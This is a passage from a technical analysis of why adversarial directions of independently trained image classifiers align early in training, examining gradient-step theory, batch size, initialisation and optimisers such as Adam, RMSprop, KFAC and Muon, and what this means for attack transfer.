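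(θ₂²/θ₁²) · [1 − (m/d + θ₁²) / (θ₁²(θ₁² + 1))]

Below the threshold, this cosine is zero in the limit. The rest of the band does not change in either case. The theorem has the same assumptions as the rank-one theorem. In simulations with tanh and 2,048 input dimensions, the measured overlap closely followed the formula. Ba and colleagues prove their gradient bounds for the squared loss and note that they also hold for the logistic loss, where the same step requires twice the learning rate.

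The first factor in the formula is the squared cosine between β̂ and β*, which depends on the batch. The second is the squared cosine between the singular vector and β̂, which depends on how well the update stands out from the initial weights. Two independent networks with the same settings have independent errors of both kinds, so the cosine between their leading singular vectors is the product of these two factors, up to sign.

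### A worked example

For a tanh network (c ≈ 0.6) with twice as many neurons as input dimensions, a batch of four images per input dimension, and b = τ = 1, the threshold is η ≈ 1.8. At η = 4, the leading singular value is about 3.3, well above the edge of the band at 2.4. The leading singular vector has a squared overlap of 0.68 with β*, so the leading vectors of two independent networks are about 47° apart. An infinitely large batch would raise the squared overlap to only about 0.80, because the initial weights would still disturb the singular vector.

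With 3,072 input dimensions, this network has 6,144 neurons. A step at learning rate η = 4 moves a typical weight vector by 3.5% of its length, and moving it by its full length would take a learning rate above 100.

The adversarial direction has no such threshold, because the a_j² terms add up even when no singular value stands apart. For a constant slope, the shared part of the adversarial direction is θ₁ times as long as the random component. For tanh it is about 0.89 θ₁ times as long, because the slopes vary. Putting these ratios into the formula ρρ′κ for the angle between two networks' adversarial directions gives:

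| Learning rate η | Leading singular vectors, B = 4d | Adversarial directions, B = 4d | Adversarial directions, B = d/24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90° | 78° | 88° |
| 2 | 78° | 62° | 88° |
| 4 | 47° | 47° | 88° |
| 10 | 39° | 39° | 88° |

The adversarial directions are already about 65° apart at the threshold, where the leading singular vectors are still unrelated. An experimenter who looked only at the singular values would therefore miss the start of the effect.

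The last column is for a batch of 128 images in 3,072 dimensions. β̂ is now five times as long as its useful part, so the threshold falls to η ≈ 0.4. At η = 4 the leading singular value is about 12 and stands out far more clearly than with the large batch. But the squared overlap of its singular vector with β* is only 0.04, because the step has mostly added one batch's sampling error to the weights. A second network has a different batch with a different error, so raising the learning rate cannot bring the two networks' leading singular vectors closer than 88°, the angle that the isotropic batch-size formula gives between β̂ and β̂′.

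The favourable case, B = 4d, would need 12,288 images per batch, which is more than all the cat and dog images in CIFAR-10. Batch size is therefore the tighter constraint for isotropic inputs.

### Very large steps

Cui, Pesce and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of feature learning in two-layer networks after one gradient-step*, describe the range in which single neurons move by about their own length. They give all output weights the same value and approximate each new weight vector as a multiple of β̂ plus a random vector. If s is the learning rate divided by √m, in the convention of Ba and colleagues, the lengths of the two parts are

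shared part: sc √(b² + τ²d/B)

random part: √(1 + s²vτ²d/B)

where v is the variance of the activation's slope. The 1 in the second formula comes from the initial weights. The other term comes from the remainders r_j.

Both parts grow with s, so even a very large step does not make the neurons of one network exactly parallel. For tanh with b = τ = 1, the angle between a weight vector and β̂ approaches 13° at B = 4d and 27° at B = d/24 as s grows. The angle between β̂ and β* does not depend on s. A very large step can therefore make every neuron in a network point in nearly the same direction while leaving that direction unrelated to the one in a second network.

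### Photographs and ordinary learning rates

Photographs favour alignment more than isotropic inputs do, because the sampling errors of different batches of photographs lie mostly in the same few directions. The step must still be large enough for these errors to have a noticeable effect.

This rough calculation for SGD assumes a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the same initial weights as before, the logistic loss, a batch size of 128 and centred CIFAR-10 pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. β̂ then has a length of about 1.2, and after one step the shared part of the adversarial direction is roughly 0.2η times as long as the random component. The two are equal at a learning rate of about 5. At 0.01, the learning rate of BenShmuel's main run, one step would turn the adversarial direction by about a tenth of a degree. Many programs also divide the pixel values by their standard deviation,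 which makes β̂ four times as long and lowers the required learning rate to a little over 1.

This fits BenShmuel's remark that with SGD the effect may occur only at a significant learning rate. The main run used Adam, where the length of the first step hardly depends on the size of the gradient.

A gradient step can align two networks without improving either of them. *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) studies one gradient step on inputs that vary unusually strongly along one direction. The step reduces the prediction error only if the variation along that direction is strong enough and the direction is related to the target. If the inputs are isotropic, or the strong direction is unrelated to the target, no choice of settings makes a model with the step better than a well-tuned model without it. In the unrelated case, the sampling errors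 of two networks would still lie largely along the strong direction.

### What the second step adds

Moniri and Hassani extend the analysis to two steps, with learning rates that grow as m^α₁ and m^α₂, where both exponents are at least 0 and less than 1/2. Whether the second step has a new effect depends on how much the first step changed the neurons' slopes.

The first step shifts the input to neuron j by about η₁c a_j β̂₁·x, where β̂₁ is the label-weighted input average of the first batch. If this shift is tiny, the slopes stay nearly the same and the second gradient has the same form as the first. If it is larger, the second gradient also contains terms with powers of the shift. The k-th power introduces the direction

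β̂₂,ₖ = (1/B) Σ_i y_i (β̂₁·x_i)^k x_i

where the sum runs over the second batch. For k = 0, this is the ordinary label-weighted average. For higher k, each image also has a weight that depends on the first step's linear prediction for it.

Each power brings a factor of about η₁/√m, so high powers matter only when the first step is large. The number of further directions that remain visible in the weight matrix is α₂/(1/2 − α₁), rounded down, up to a limit that depends on the activation. There are none if α₁ + α₂ is less than 1/2. In particular, a first step at a constant learning rate never leads to further directions in the second step, however large the second rate is within the permitted range. The two updates then simply add:

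W₂ ≈ W₀ + c a (η₁β̂₁ + η₂β̂₂,₀)ᵀ

When the updates from two steps simply add, their effect depends on whether the steps reuse a batch. Two steps on the same batch are equivalent to one step at the rate η₁ + η₂. The shared part grows relative to the random weights, but the batch's sampling error grows with it, so the cosine κ between two networks' shared updates does not change. If each step uses a fresh batch of the same size at the same rate, the two steps are equivalent to one step at twice the rate on twice as many images, and both ρ and κ increase.

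Extending this to more small steps gives an idea of how alignment should develop. Take the tanh network again, with isotropic inputs, 128 images per batch and η = 0.5 at each step:

| Steps | Fresh batches | Same batch each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88° | 88° |
| 10 | 74° | 88° |
| 24 | 60° | 88° |

The table assumes that the error weights of the images stay constant as the outputs grow. Moniri and Hassani ensure this by using the correlation loss. With the logistic loss, the weights shrink once a network classifies images confidently, which would slow the process.

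BenShmuel's networks see fresh images throughout the 79 steps of the first epoch, so any class signal should accumulate steadily. Alignment from the covariance of photographs alone would not grow steadily, because adding independent sampling errors changes only the typical length of their sum. The angle would wander, and the correlation could change sign. A plot of the signed correlation over the first 20 steps, averaged over many pairs of networks, would distinguish the two patterns.

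### When further directions appear

When the steps are large, reusing a batch can reveal a part of the target that a fresh batch would miss. Suppose the target has no linear part, so that β̂₁ contains only sampling error. On a fresh batch, the predictions β̂₁·x_i carry no information about the labels, and Moniri and Hassani prove that none of the second-step directions aligns with the target. On a reused batch, image i contributed to β̂₁, so its prediction contains about d/B times its own label. Raising that prediction to a power can expose a part of the target that a linear average misses.

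One experiment used the target z³ − 3z, where z is the projection of the input on one hidden direction. The network had 20,000 tanh neurons and 14,000 input dimensions, and trained on 40,000 examples with α₁ = 0.3 and α₂ = 0.4. The weight matrix had one singular value separate from the rest after the first step and two after the second. The second singular vector aligned with the hidden direction when both steps used the same batch, but not when each step used a fresh one.

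Two networks that each reuse their own batch could thus come to share a direction that neither found in its first step, but its effect on their adversarial directions should be small at first. In the sum over neurons, the contribution of the k-th direction contains a_j raised to the power k + 2. For odd k, these terms have both signs and largely cancel. For even k, they add up, but their total is smaller than the contribution of the second step's ordinary label-weighted average by a factor of about (η₁/√m)^k. The ordinary averages therefore still dominate the adversarial direction, even when additional directions are already visible in the singular values.

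Montanari (2026), in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, studies networks with a small, fixed number of neurons trained over many steps. Gradient descent first passes through regions with large gradients and learns the directions those gradients span. It then finds the target's hidden directions only if the number of examples per input dimension exceeds a threshold.

### Weights that training never reaches

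An SGD update to a first-layer weight vector is a weighted sum of training images, so it cannot change the component perpendicular to all of them. CIFAR-10 inputs have 3,072 dimensions, so one step on 128 images leaves the weight vector unchanged in a subspace of at least 2,944 dimensions. This subspace contains about 96% of the squared length of the random component.

This random remainder differs between networks, and the shared update can outweigh it but not remove it. Even if two networks agreed perfectly in the directions that training reaches, the shared part would have to be 1.8 times as long as the remainder for their adversarial directions to be 40° apart.

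More steps reach more dimensions, but some data never fill the input space. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, make the same assumption about the data as Melamed and Caruana: a linear subspace with ℓ dimensions perpendicular to it. They train only the first layer and start from weight vectors of length about 1 and output weights of ±1/√m. If k neurons are active at an input, the part of the input gradient perpendicular to the data has length at least

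√(kℓ / (2md))

with probability at least 1 − exp(−ℓ/16). The bound does not depend on the number of training steps. If half the neurons are active and ℓ is close to d, the perpendicular part has a length of at least about 0.5, compared with about 0.7 for the whole gradient before training.

Under further conditions, Melamed and colleagues prove that a small change perpendicular to the data flips the prediction, and that the same direction works for every input. That direction is a signed sum of the network's initial weights, so there is no reason to expect an attack along it to transfer to a second network. The proof requires ℓ to be much larger than the number of neurons. At d = 3,072, it covers only networks with at most eight hidden neurons, although Melamed and colleagues regard this as a limitation of their technique.

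Photographs only roughly satisfy the assumption about the data. In CIFAR-10, 98 principal components carry 90% of the variance and 216 carry 95%. Training also changes the weights along the remaining 2,856 components, but slowly at first, because the images vary little along them. The subspace is therefore a better approximation for the first few steps than for a fully trained network.

### Smaller initial weights

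Reducing the initial weights is an alternative to taking a larger step. In a ReLU network, dividing the first-layer weights by 10 leaves their first update nearly the same but makes their random component a tenth as long. If the output weights stay fixed, this has the same effect on the adversarial direction as increasing the learning rate tenfold.

Dividing the output weights by 10 as well cancels this advantage in the first step. The random component has one factor of a_j and the shared part has two, so the ratio between them returns to its original value. Early alignment therefore depends on the size of the first-layer weights relative to the output weights.

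Melamed and colleagues prove that the gradient perpendicular to the data shrinks in proportion to the initial first-layer weights. If each weight starts with a variance of 1/(2d²) instead of 1/d, the perpendicular gradient has length at most 1/√d. An attacker who uses only perpendicular directions would then need a change about as large as the input, assuming the input has length √d and the output is of order 1.

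They also trained three-layer networks on random points from a 28-dimensional sphere in a 784-dimensional space, and on handwritten digits projected onto their first 32 principal components. They divided the first layer's initial weights by various factors and attacked 200 points in each dataset. With smaller initial weights, attacks had to change the inputs more, whether they were restricted to directions perpendicular to the data or could use any direction. The size of the initial weights made almost no difference to attacks within the data subspace.

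Smaller initial weights could both help and hinder transfer. They remove the weaknesses specific to one network and leave those that come from the data. Each network therefore becomes harder to attack, but the attacks that still work are more likely to lie in directions that other networks share. Melamed and colleagues attacked single networks and did not test transfer between networks.

Their second remedy is L2 regularisation, which adds a penalty of λ/2 times the squared length of the weights to the loss. Each step then multiplies the perpendicular components by 1 − ηλ, so T steps multiply them by (1 − ηλ)^T. This is too slow to affect early alignment. With the common value λ = 0.0005 and a learning rate of η = 0.01, halving the components takes about 139,000 steps, or some 1,750 epochs of training on cats and dogs.

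### Training close to initialisation

Very wide networks can fit their training data while each neuron hardly moves, which theorists call "lazy" training, so their adversarial directions keep a random component. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Ullah and colleagues, 2022) shows that such networks remain as vulnerable as untrained ones. The result covers two-layer ReLU networks in which every weight vector stays within C₀/√m of its starting point, where m is the network's width and C₀ is a constant. Inputs have length 1, and initial weight vectors have length about √d, where d is the input dimension.

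The input gradient starts with a length of order √d. The movement of all the weight vectors together adds at most C₀ to it. Training also opens or closes the gates of only about √m of the m neurons, and their contribution is negligible in wide networks. A single step of relative size 1/√d along the gradient therefore still flips the prediction. The result holds for any training method that keeps the weights this close to their starting values.

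The same bounds imply that the learned part of the adversarial direction is at most about C₀/√d times as long as the random part. Even if two networks had identical learned parts, this would add only a term of order 1/d to the cosine between their adversarial directions, so the directions would stay close to 90° apart.

The theorem requires a width between d^2.4 and a constant times exp(d^0.24). At d = 3,072, d^2.4 is about 230 million and exp(d^0.24) is below 1,000, so no width qualifies unless the constant is very large. The experiments are more informative about networks of ordinary size. In them, accuracy under attack increased as the researchers allowed the weights to move further from their starting values.

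Whether training is lazy depends on the scale of the output as well as the width. Ba and colleagues trained two versions of a ReLU network with 5,120 neurons and 512 input dimensions to fit a target made of two ReLU neurons. They trained both until the loss fell below 0.001. In the version with the output divided by an additional √m, the weight vectors moved far from their initial values and aligned with the target's two directions. In the version without that factor, they stayed close to their initial values.

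## How the optimiser changes the first steps

With plain SGD at a learning rate of 0.01, one step would turn a network's adversarial direction by about a tenth of a degree. BenShmuel's main run used Adam at the same learning rate, and the angle between the two networks' adversarial directions fell by 50°. Adam's first step uses only the sign of each gradient entry, which makes the step far larger and also changes its direction.

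### Adam's first step

Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, describe an optimiser that keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient g and one of the gradient's square:

m_t = β₁ m_{t−1} + (1 − β₁) g_t

v_t = β₂ v_{t−1} + (1 − β₂) g_t²

The usual decay rates are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999; they have nothing to do with the label-weighted input average β̂. Both averages start at zero, so their early values are too small. Adam corrects this bias by dividing m_t by 1 − β₁^t and v_t by 1 − β₂^t. It then changes the weight by

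−η m̂_t / (√v̂_t + ε)

where the hats mark the corrected averages and ε is a small constant, usually 10⁻⁸, that prevents division by zero.

At Adam's first step, m₁ is 0.1g and v₁ is 0.001g². Bias correction rescales these to g and g², so each weight changes by −η g/(|g| + ε). Every weight whose gradient is well above ε in magnitude moves up or down by almost exactly η, while a weight with zero gradient doesn't move.

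Adam's first step is the same as a step of sign descent, a method that replaces each gradient entry with its sign. Multiplying the whole gradient by a positive constant therefore doesn't change the step. For example, dividing the pixel values by their standard deviation makes SGD's first update to the first layer about four times as large but leaves Adam's unchanged.

Although ε is tiny, its position can affect the size of the first steps. Kingma and Ba add it after taking the square root, as does PyTorch. BenShmuel instead uses √(g² + ε), so ε affects gradients of about 10⁻⁴ rather than 10⁻⁸. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons, a batch of 128 centred CIFAR-10 images gives first-layer gradient entries of about 2 × 10⁻⁴. With ε inside the root, a typical entry then produces a step of 0.89η.

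The placement of ε matters more in deep networks because, under PyTorch's default initialisation, each additional hidden layer of the same width makes the first-layer gradient about 2.4 times smaller. If ε were inside the root, a typical step with two additional layers would be about a third of η, and for much smaller gradients Adam would behave like SGD with a learning rate of 10,000η. All these gradients still produce a full step when ε is outside the root.

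### The signs of a rank-one update

Suppose first that the neurons are linear, so that the gradient is exactly rank-one. The update to pixel k's weight in neuron j is then proportional to a_j β̂_k, and its sign is

sign(a_j β̂_k) = sign(a_j) sign(β̂_k)

The matrix of signs is also rank-one, because every neuron receives the same pattern of pluses and minuses, with every sign flipped if a_j is negative. Every update vector has length η√d, whereas under SGD the lengths are proportional to |a_j|.

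With ReLU, neuron j receives the pattern p_j = sign(cβ̂ + r_j), multiplied by the sign of a_j. The remainder r_j can reverse the sign wherever β̂ is small. If the images are perpendicular and each gate is open for half of them, a neuron's pattern differs from that of β̂ at a quarter of the pixels, and the patterns of two neurons differ at a third. The angle between two neurons' patterns is therefore about 70°, compared with 60° under SGD.

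Adam also gives full-sized updates to neurons that are off for most of the batch, which SGD barely moves.

Even so, the neurons' contributions to the adversarial direction still add up. If the output weights stay fixed, the first step adds

η Σ_j |a_j| s_j p_j

to the input gradient, where s_j is the slope of neuron j at the test image. Under SGD, the corresponding coefficient contains a_j². With Adam, the size of the movement no longer depends on a_j, so only one factor of |a_j| remains. It is still positive, so neurons with opposite output weights do not cancel.

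### Step sizes under the default initialisation

BenShmuel does not say how the networks were initialised. In PyTorch, a fully connected layer with d inputs starts with weights drawn uniformly between −1/√d and 1/√d (*Source code for torch.nn.modules.linear*). Their standard deviation is 1/√(3d), which is 0.0104 for a layer that takes the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image. A step of 0.01 is therefore almost as large as a typical starting weight in that layer.

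The table combines this with the formula for the adversarial direction. It assumes one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons, default initialisation in both layers, fixed output weights, centred pixel values between 0 and 1, and a batch size of 128.

| Learning rate | Adam: change in each weight ÷ its typical starting size | Adam: shared part ÷ random component | SGD: shared part ÷ random component |
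|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 96% | 10 | 0.003 |
| 0.001 | 9.6% | 1 | 0.0003 |
| 0.0001 | 0.96% | 0.1 | 0.00003 |

For this network, SGD would need a learning rate of about 33 to have the same effect as Adam at 0.01. Across the three Adam rates, the shared part ranges from dominant at the highest to negligible at the lowest. If the two networks' shared updates were about 26° apart, their adversarial directions after one Adam step would be about 27° apart at the highest rate, 63° at the middle rate and 89.5° at the lowest.

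The first row is the least certain because, at a learning rate of 0.01, a_j also changes by 0.02, compared with a typical starting value of 0.026. This change can strengthen or weaken the shared part, depending on the image and the neuron.

The ratio for Adam grows as the square root of the number of neurons, because each neuron moves equally far however many there are, whereas the ratio for SGD does not depend on width under this initialisation. Under Adam, a wide network should therefore align more strongly than a narrow one at the same learning rate, provided that the two batches give similar shared updates.

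In convolutional networks, the first layer has far fewer inputs per neuron, so its starting weights are larger. The same initialisation rule gives a standard deviation of 0.11 for the 3 × 3 colour filters of BenShmuel's Architecture B. At the run's learning rate of 0.001, one Adam step moves each first-layer weight by only 0.9% of its typical size. Weights in the second layer, which has 1,152 inputs per filter, move by about 6%, so changes in later layers of these networks may contribute more to early alignment than changes in the first.

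### Whether the signs make the networks more alike

BenShmuel attributes Adam's stronger effect to its larger steps, since gradient entries are usually much smaller than 1. That explains why the shared part can outweigh the random starting weights after one step. But two networks align only if their shared parts are similar, and taking the signs of the gradient entries could also affect that similarity.

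For two vectors with Gaussian entries and cosine κ, the cosine between their sign patterns is (2/π) arcsin κ. Keeping only the signs would therefore reduce a cosine of 0.9 to 0.71, and one of 0.3 to 0.19. The remainders largely prevent this reduction. Nearly all neurons have a positive sign at pixels where β̂ is strongly positive, but the remainders give some neurons a negative sign where β̂ is only slightly positive. The average over neurons therefore keeps some information about the size of β̂.

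With half-open gates and unrelated remainders, the average patterns of two wide networks have cosine

(6/π) arcsin(κ/2)

This is 0.89 for κ = 0.9 and 0.29 for κ = 0.3, almost the same as without signs. The two label-weighted averages would still need a cosine of about 0.78 to reach the 40° angle of the main run. For centred images, Adam can explain why the first step was large enough, but not why the two networks moved in such similar directions.

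With uncentred images, however, the mean image makes most entries of β̂ positive or most of them negative, depending on which class is more common in the batch. Taking signs makes such a vector more uniform. In the earlier estimate for uncentred CIFAR-10 pixels, the mean-image term was typically 1.9 times as long as the rest of β̂. If we treat the mean image as uniform grey and the rest as independent noise, the folded angle is 38° between two such vectors and 27° between their sign patterns.

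So Adam could have lowered the folded angle in the main run if the pixels were uncentred, whether or not the two networks moved the same way. One could check this from the training images alone by comparing the angles between label-weighted averages before and after taking signs.

Taking signs also lets training change the weights in directions that SGD cannot reach in one step. An SGD update has no component perpendicular to all the images in the batch, but its sign pattern generally does. If the entries of β̂ are Gaussian, the angle between β̂ and its sign pattern is 37°, and 36% of the pattern's squared length is perpendicular to β̂. The shared update can now add to the starting weights in the directions SGD could not reach, but it does not remove them.

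### Momentum, RMSprop and bias correction

In its usual form, SGD with momentum takes the same first step as plain SGD. Each later step adds a fraction of the previous one, commonly 0.9. If the gradient stays the same, ten steps with momentum move the weights about four times as far as ten without it. In the 1,000-neuron example, at a learning rate of 0.01, the shared part would still be only about an eighth the size of the random component. This fits BenShmuel's finding that the effect is weaker with SGD, with or without momentum.

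Like Adam, RMSprop divides each gradient by the square root of a running average of squared gradients, but it usually leaves the average's initial bias uncorrected. In PyTorch's RMSprop, the average starts at zero and the default decay rate is 0.99. After one step the average is only 0.01g², so the weight moves by 10η. At the default learning rate of 0.01, every weight with a non-negligible gradient moves by 0.1, nearly ten times the typical starting weight in the first layer of a fully connected CIFAR-10 network. If the gradients kept the same size and sign, the second step would be about 7η and the tenth about 3η.

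Other versions of RMSprop take quite different first steps. In the first version of TensorFlow, the average starts at 1 instead of 0, according to the documentation of Optax, another optimisation library. Small gradients hardly change that value, so the first step is nearly the same as an SGD step. BenShmuel reports early alignment with RMSprop but does not name the version or its settings. Depending on these, the first step could be ten times larger than Adam's or thousands of times smaller at the same learning rate.

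Without bias correction of either moment estimate, Adam's first step would be about 3.2η (0.1/√0.001 times η). Kingma and Ba introduced bias correction partly to avoid large early steps, and found that leaving it out could make training diverge when β₂ is close to 1.

The effect of bias correction depends on the decay rates β₁ and β₂. *Adam Simplified* (2025) argues that bias correction amounts to a hidden learning-rate schedule. When β₁ and β₂ are equal, it brings no benefit and can harm training unless the learning rate follows a suitable schedule. If both are 0.95, for example, the first step is 0.22η without bias correction and η with it.

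Bias correction also increases the first batch's influence on later steps. Part of that batch's gradient remains in the running average for many steps, while the correction enlarges the average. If gradients stay about the same size, the first batch eventually contributes about three times as much to the total movement as a batch from later in training, and its sampling error is weighted equally heavily. *AdamD* (2021) proposes correcting only the average of squared gradients, which reduces the first step to 0.1η and gives all batches equal weight. Comparing the two forms of correction would show how much early alignment depends on the first batch.

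### After the first step

From the second step on, Adam's movement depends on how well successive gradients agree. If g₁ and g₂ are a weight's first two gradients, its second movement is approximately

−η (0.47 g₁ + 0.53 g₂) / √((g₁² + g₂²)/2)

If the two gradients are equal, the weight moves by η again. If they are equal in size but opposite in sign, the weight moves by only about 0.05η. If the second is much larger than the first, the weight moves by 0.74η.

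Weights whose gradients keep their sign continue to move by about η per step. For gradients that vary randomly around zero, the typical movement falls to about 0.33η by the tenth step and eventually to 0.23η. The first step is therefore unusually sensitive to the sampling error of a single batch, and later steps depend increasingly on what the batches have in common.

*Understanding the Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Adam in Learning Neural Networks* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that sign descent can approximate Adam throughout training on small batches if each gradient entry is, up to logarithmic factors, at least about as large as the learning rate. The estimated entries of 2 × 10⁻⁴ in the example network would meet this condition at a learning rate of 0.0001 but not at 0.01. Sign descent may therefore approximate Adam poorly after the main run's first step.

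Their analysis also suggests that larger batches don't always help Adam find a common signal. In their model, each image contains one patch with the class signal and another with noise. Two-layer convolutional networks trained with large-batch Adam end up fitting the noise, while small-batch training with suitable weight decay learns the signal. This result applies to the end of training; at the first step, a larger batch still gives a more accurate estimate of β̂.

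### When neurons receive different signs

*The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studies data for which sign descent does not keep the neurons alike. The inputs have two informative coordinates. One class forms a single cluster on the left, and the other forms two clusters on the right, one above and one below the horizontal axis. The second coordinate therefore helps identify the class, but it averages zero in both classes. With unlimited data, β̂ points exactly along the first coordinate.

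A ReLU neuron that initially points slightly upwards responds more to the upper cluster, so its gradient also has a small upward component. In one example, the clusters are centred at (−0.375, 0) and (0.225, ±0.3), each with a standard deviation of 0.1. For a neuron with a positive output weight that points 20° above the horizontal axis, the gradient formula gives a first update proportional to (4.4, 0.49). A neuron that points 20° below the axis receives (4.4, −0.49). The two updates are only 13° apart.

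Sign descent turns them into (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular. The second coordinate comes entirely from the remainders, because β̂ has no component there, and taking signs makes it as large as the first. The sign matrix is rank-one only when the shared part is strong enough to determine the signs.

Vasudeva and colleagues prove that this difference persists. For two-dimensional inputs, fixed output weights and sufficiently separated clusters, gradient descent with very small steps turns every neuron towards (1, 0) or (−1, 0). The network then uses only the first coordinate and has a straight decision boundary. With sign descent, neurons with positive output weights settle along one of two diagonals, depending on whether they started above or below the axis. Neurons with negative output weights alternate between two diagonals and end up pointing along (−1, 0). The boundary then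 bends and is closer to the best possible one.

Networks trained with Adam also learned more varied features in these experiments. In one, each digit had a coloured patch that identified its class during training but had the wrong colour in the test. A network trained with SGD reached 66.6% accuracy and one trained with Adam reached 86%. The SGD network's predictions agreed with a linear model's 95.5% of the time, compared with 84% for the Adam network.

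Adam can thus enlarge the direction that all neurons share while also increasing the differences between neurons. Greater differences between neurons need not make two networks less alike. In the cluster example, the data determine both diagonals, and the random starting weights only assign neurons to them. Two wide networks will each have about half of their positive neurons on each diagonal, so their adversarial directions should be similar. Networks with only a few neurons could divide them unevenly and differ more. Vasudeva and colleagues compared optimisers rather than pairs of networks with different starting weights, so their results do not show which effect is stronger for photographs.

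Networks trained with different optimisers may differ more in directions that matter little for the task. Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023), in *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*, trained networks on seven datasets with SGD, Adam and RMSprop. All three gave similar accuracy on unaltered data, but the SGD networks resisted noise and adversarial changes much better. The researchers could remove some spatial frequencies, mostly fine detail, from the data without affecting accuracy, yet networks trained with Adam or RMSprop were sensitive to changes in those frequencies.

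Ma and colleagues argue that training does not constrain how a network uses such irrelevant information. If so, two networks trained with Adam could learn to use it differently, even if their first steps were very similar. Measuring the angle between their adversarial directions separately for coarse and fine image detail would test this.

### Preconditioned updates

In photographs, all the pixels have similar variances, but a combination of pixels such as overall brightness varies much more than most fine patterns. Adam rescales each weight separately, so it cannot remove this imbalance between combinations.

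Layer-wise preconditioning can. These methods multiply a layer's whole gradient matrix by other matrices, one on each side. Zhang and colleagues analyse a simplified version of one of them, KFAC. For the first layer, it replaces β̂ with

(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹ β̂

where Σ̂ is the covariance of the inputs estimated from the batch, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant. This is the solution of ridge regression, a standard method for fitting a linear function. It undoes the extra weight that SGD gives to high-variance directions. With many more examples than input dimensions and λ close to zero, the learned direction converges to the target direction β*, even when the inputs vary unequally.

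In one of the paper's experiments, inputs had 200 dimensions, half with variance 1 + s and half with variance 1 − s, and each update used 6,000 examples. As s grew, the direction learned by SGD moved away from β*, while the one learned by KFAC stayed accurate. The paper's formula gives a cosine of 0.95 for SGD at s = 0 and 0.72 at s = 0.9. In a separate test on a linear network, several optimisers reduced the training loss, but KFAC recovered the useful directions best. Adam was only slightly better than SGD.

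Zhang and colleagues' formula implies that KFAC should weaken the alignment that comes from image covariance alone, though they did not measure adversarial directions. If Σ were known exactly, the sampling error after KFAC's correction would have covariance Σ⁻¹/B. For the extended CIFAR-10 spectrum, this would raise the error's effective dimension from 8.5 to about 2,000 and lower the typical cosine between two networks' errors to about 0.02.

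A batch of 128 images is far too small to estimate a covariance matrix in 3,072 dimensions, so λ would have to be large and the real reduction would be smaller. With very large batches, both methods should still give the networks the same direction, which would be biased with SGD and correct with KFAC.

### Predictions for warm-up and Muon

No measurements of early alignment under learning-rate warm-up or Muon appear to have come out by December 2026, so their effects remain predictions.

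Warm-up starts training with a small learning rate and raises it over many steps. Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, note that warm-up gradually reduces the sharpness of the loss, which is how strongly the loss curves as the weights change. This helps training tolerate a high learning rate later.

If Adam's learning rate rises linearly to 0.01 over 100 steps, the first step has a rate of only 0.0001. In the 1,000-neuron example, the shared part of that step is a tenth as long as the random component, so the adversarial directions should barely move towards each other. If most gradients keep their signs, the total movement reaches 0.001 after four steps and 0.01 after fourteen. Warm-up should therefore delay strong alignment by at least a dozen steps.

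Adam should also change the cause of the alignment. After fourteen steps, the movement combines fourteen batches, with more weight on the earlier ones because their gradients stay in Adam's running average. This reduces sampling error about as much as averaging thirteen equally weighted batches. In the earlier example, where the average cat and the average dog differ by a tenth of a standard deviation at every pixel, the expected cosine between two networks' shared updates would rise from 0.24 for one batch of 128 to about 0.80, if averaging signs works roughly as well as averaging gradients. Alignment would start later, but it would depend more on the classes and have a more consistent sign. If the networks used independent shuffles of the same data, each would have seen about 18% of the other's images after fourteen steps, so an experiment should give them separate halves of the training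 data.

Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, makes all the non-zero singular values of an update matrix approximately equal. A first-layer gradient from 128 images has at most 128 non-zero singular values. If there are 128, with one belonging to the shared direction and the rest to the remainders, Muon shrinks the shared part to about 1/√128, or 1/11, of its size in an exactly rank-one update with the same Frobenius norm.

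However, the other 127 directions should not change the adversarial direction much. In the leading part of the gradient, the neurons' movements are nearly proportional to their output weights a_j. In the other parts, the movements are nearly perpendicular to the output weights, so they largely cancel when the network combines its neurons. Muon should therefore weaken early alignment mainly by limiting the length of the shared part. In the 1,000-neuron example, with a learning rate of 0.02 and no further scaling, the shared part after one step would be about 2% as long as the random component.

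This applies only if Muon trains the first layer. Its designers intended it for hidden layers, and many programs use Adam for the first and last layers. In a network trained that way, the first-layer weights would still take Adam's full sign step, and early alignment could remain strong.

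## What early alignment means for attacks and for trained networks

An attack may fail to transfer between two networks even when the angle between their adversarial directions is small, because transfer also depends on the sign of the correlation, the target network and how large a change the attacker can make.

### How much a shared direction helps an attacker

To first order, a step of length ε along the substitute's adversarial direction changes the target's loss by ε cos θ times the length of the target's gradient, where θ is the unfolded angle between the two networks' adversarial directions. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* derives this formula and notes that the length of the target's gradient limits how much the attack can raise the loss, whichever substitute the attacker uses. The length of the substitute's gradient doesn't matter, because the attacker rescales the step to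 length ε.

Attacks can transfer better from one network to another than the reverse if the networks' gradients differ in length. *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization* (Adam, Smirnov and colleagues, 2019) considers two classifiers that give the same outputs on the training images but have gradients of different lengths. The angle between the gradients is the same whichever classifier is attacked, but a step of a given size does more harm to the classifier with the longer gradient.

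If a direct attack on the target needs a step of length D to change the prediction, a transferred step must be longer than D/cos θ:

| Angle between the networks' directions | Required length ÷ length for a direct attack |
|---|---|
| 40° | 1.3 |
| 60° | 2.0 |
| 74° | 3.6 |
| 85° | 11 |
| 89° | 57 |
| 90° or more | No length is enough |

At 40°, roughly the angle in BenShmuel's main run, an attacker would lose little by using a substitute network's adversarial direction instead of the target's, provided the cosine between the two is positive. If the cosine is negative, the same step lowers the target's loss and makes a correct prediction harder to change.

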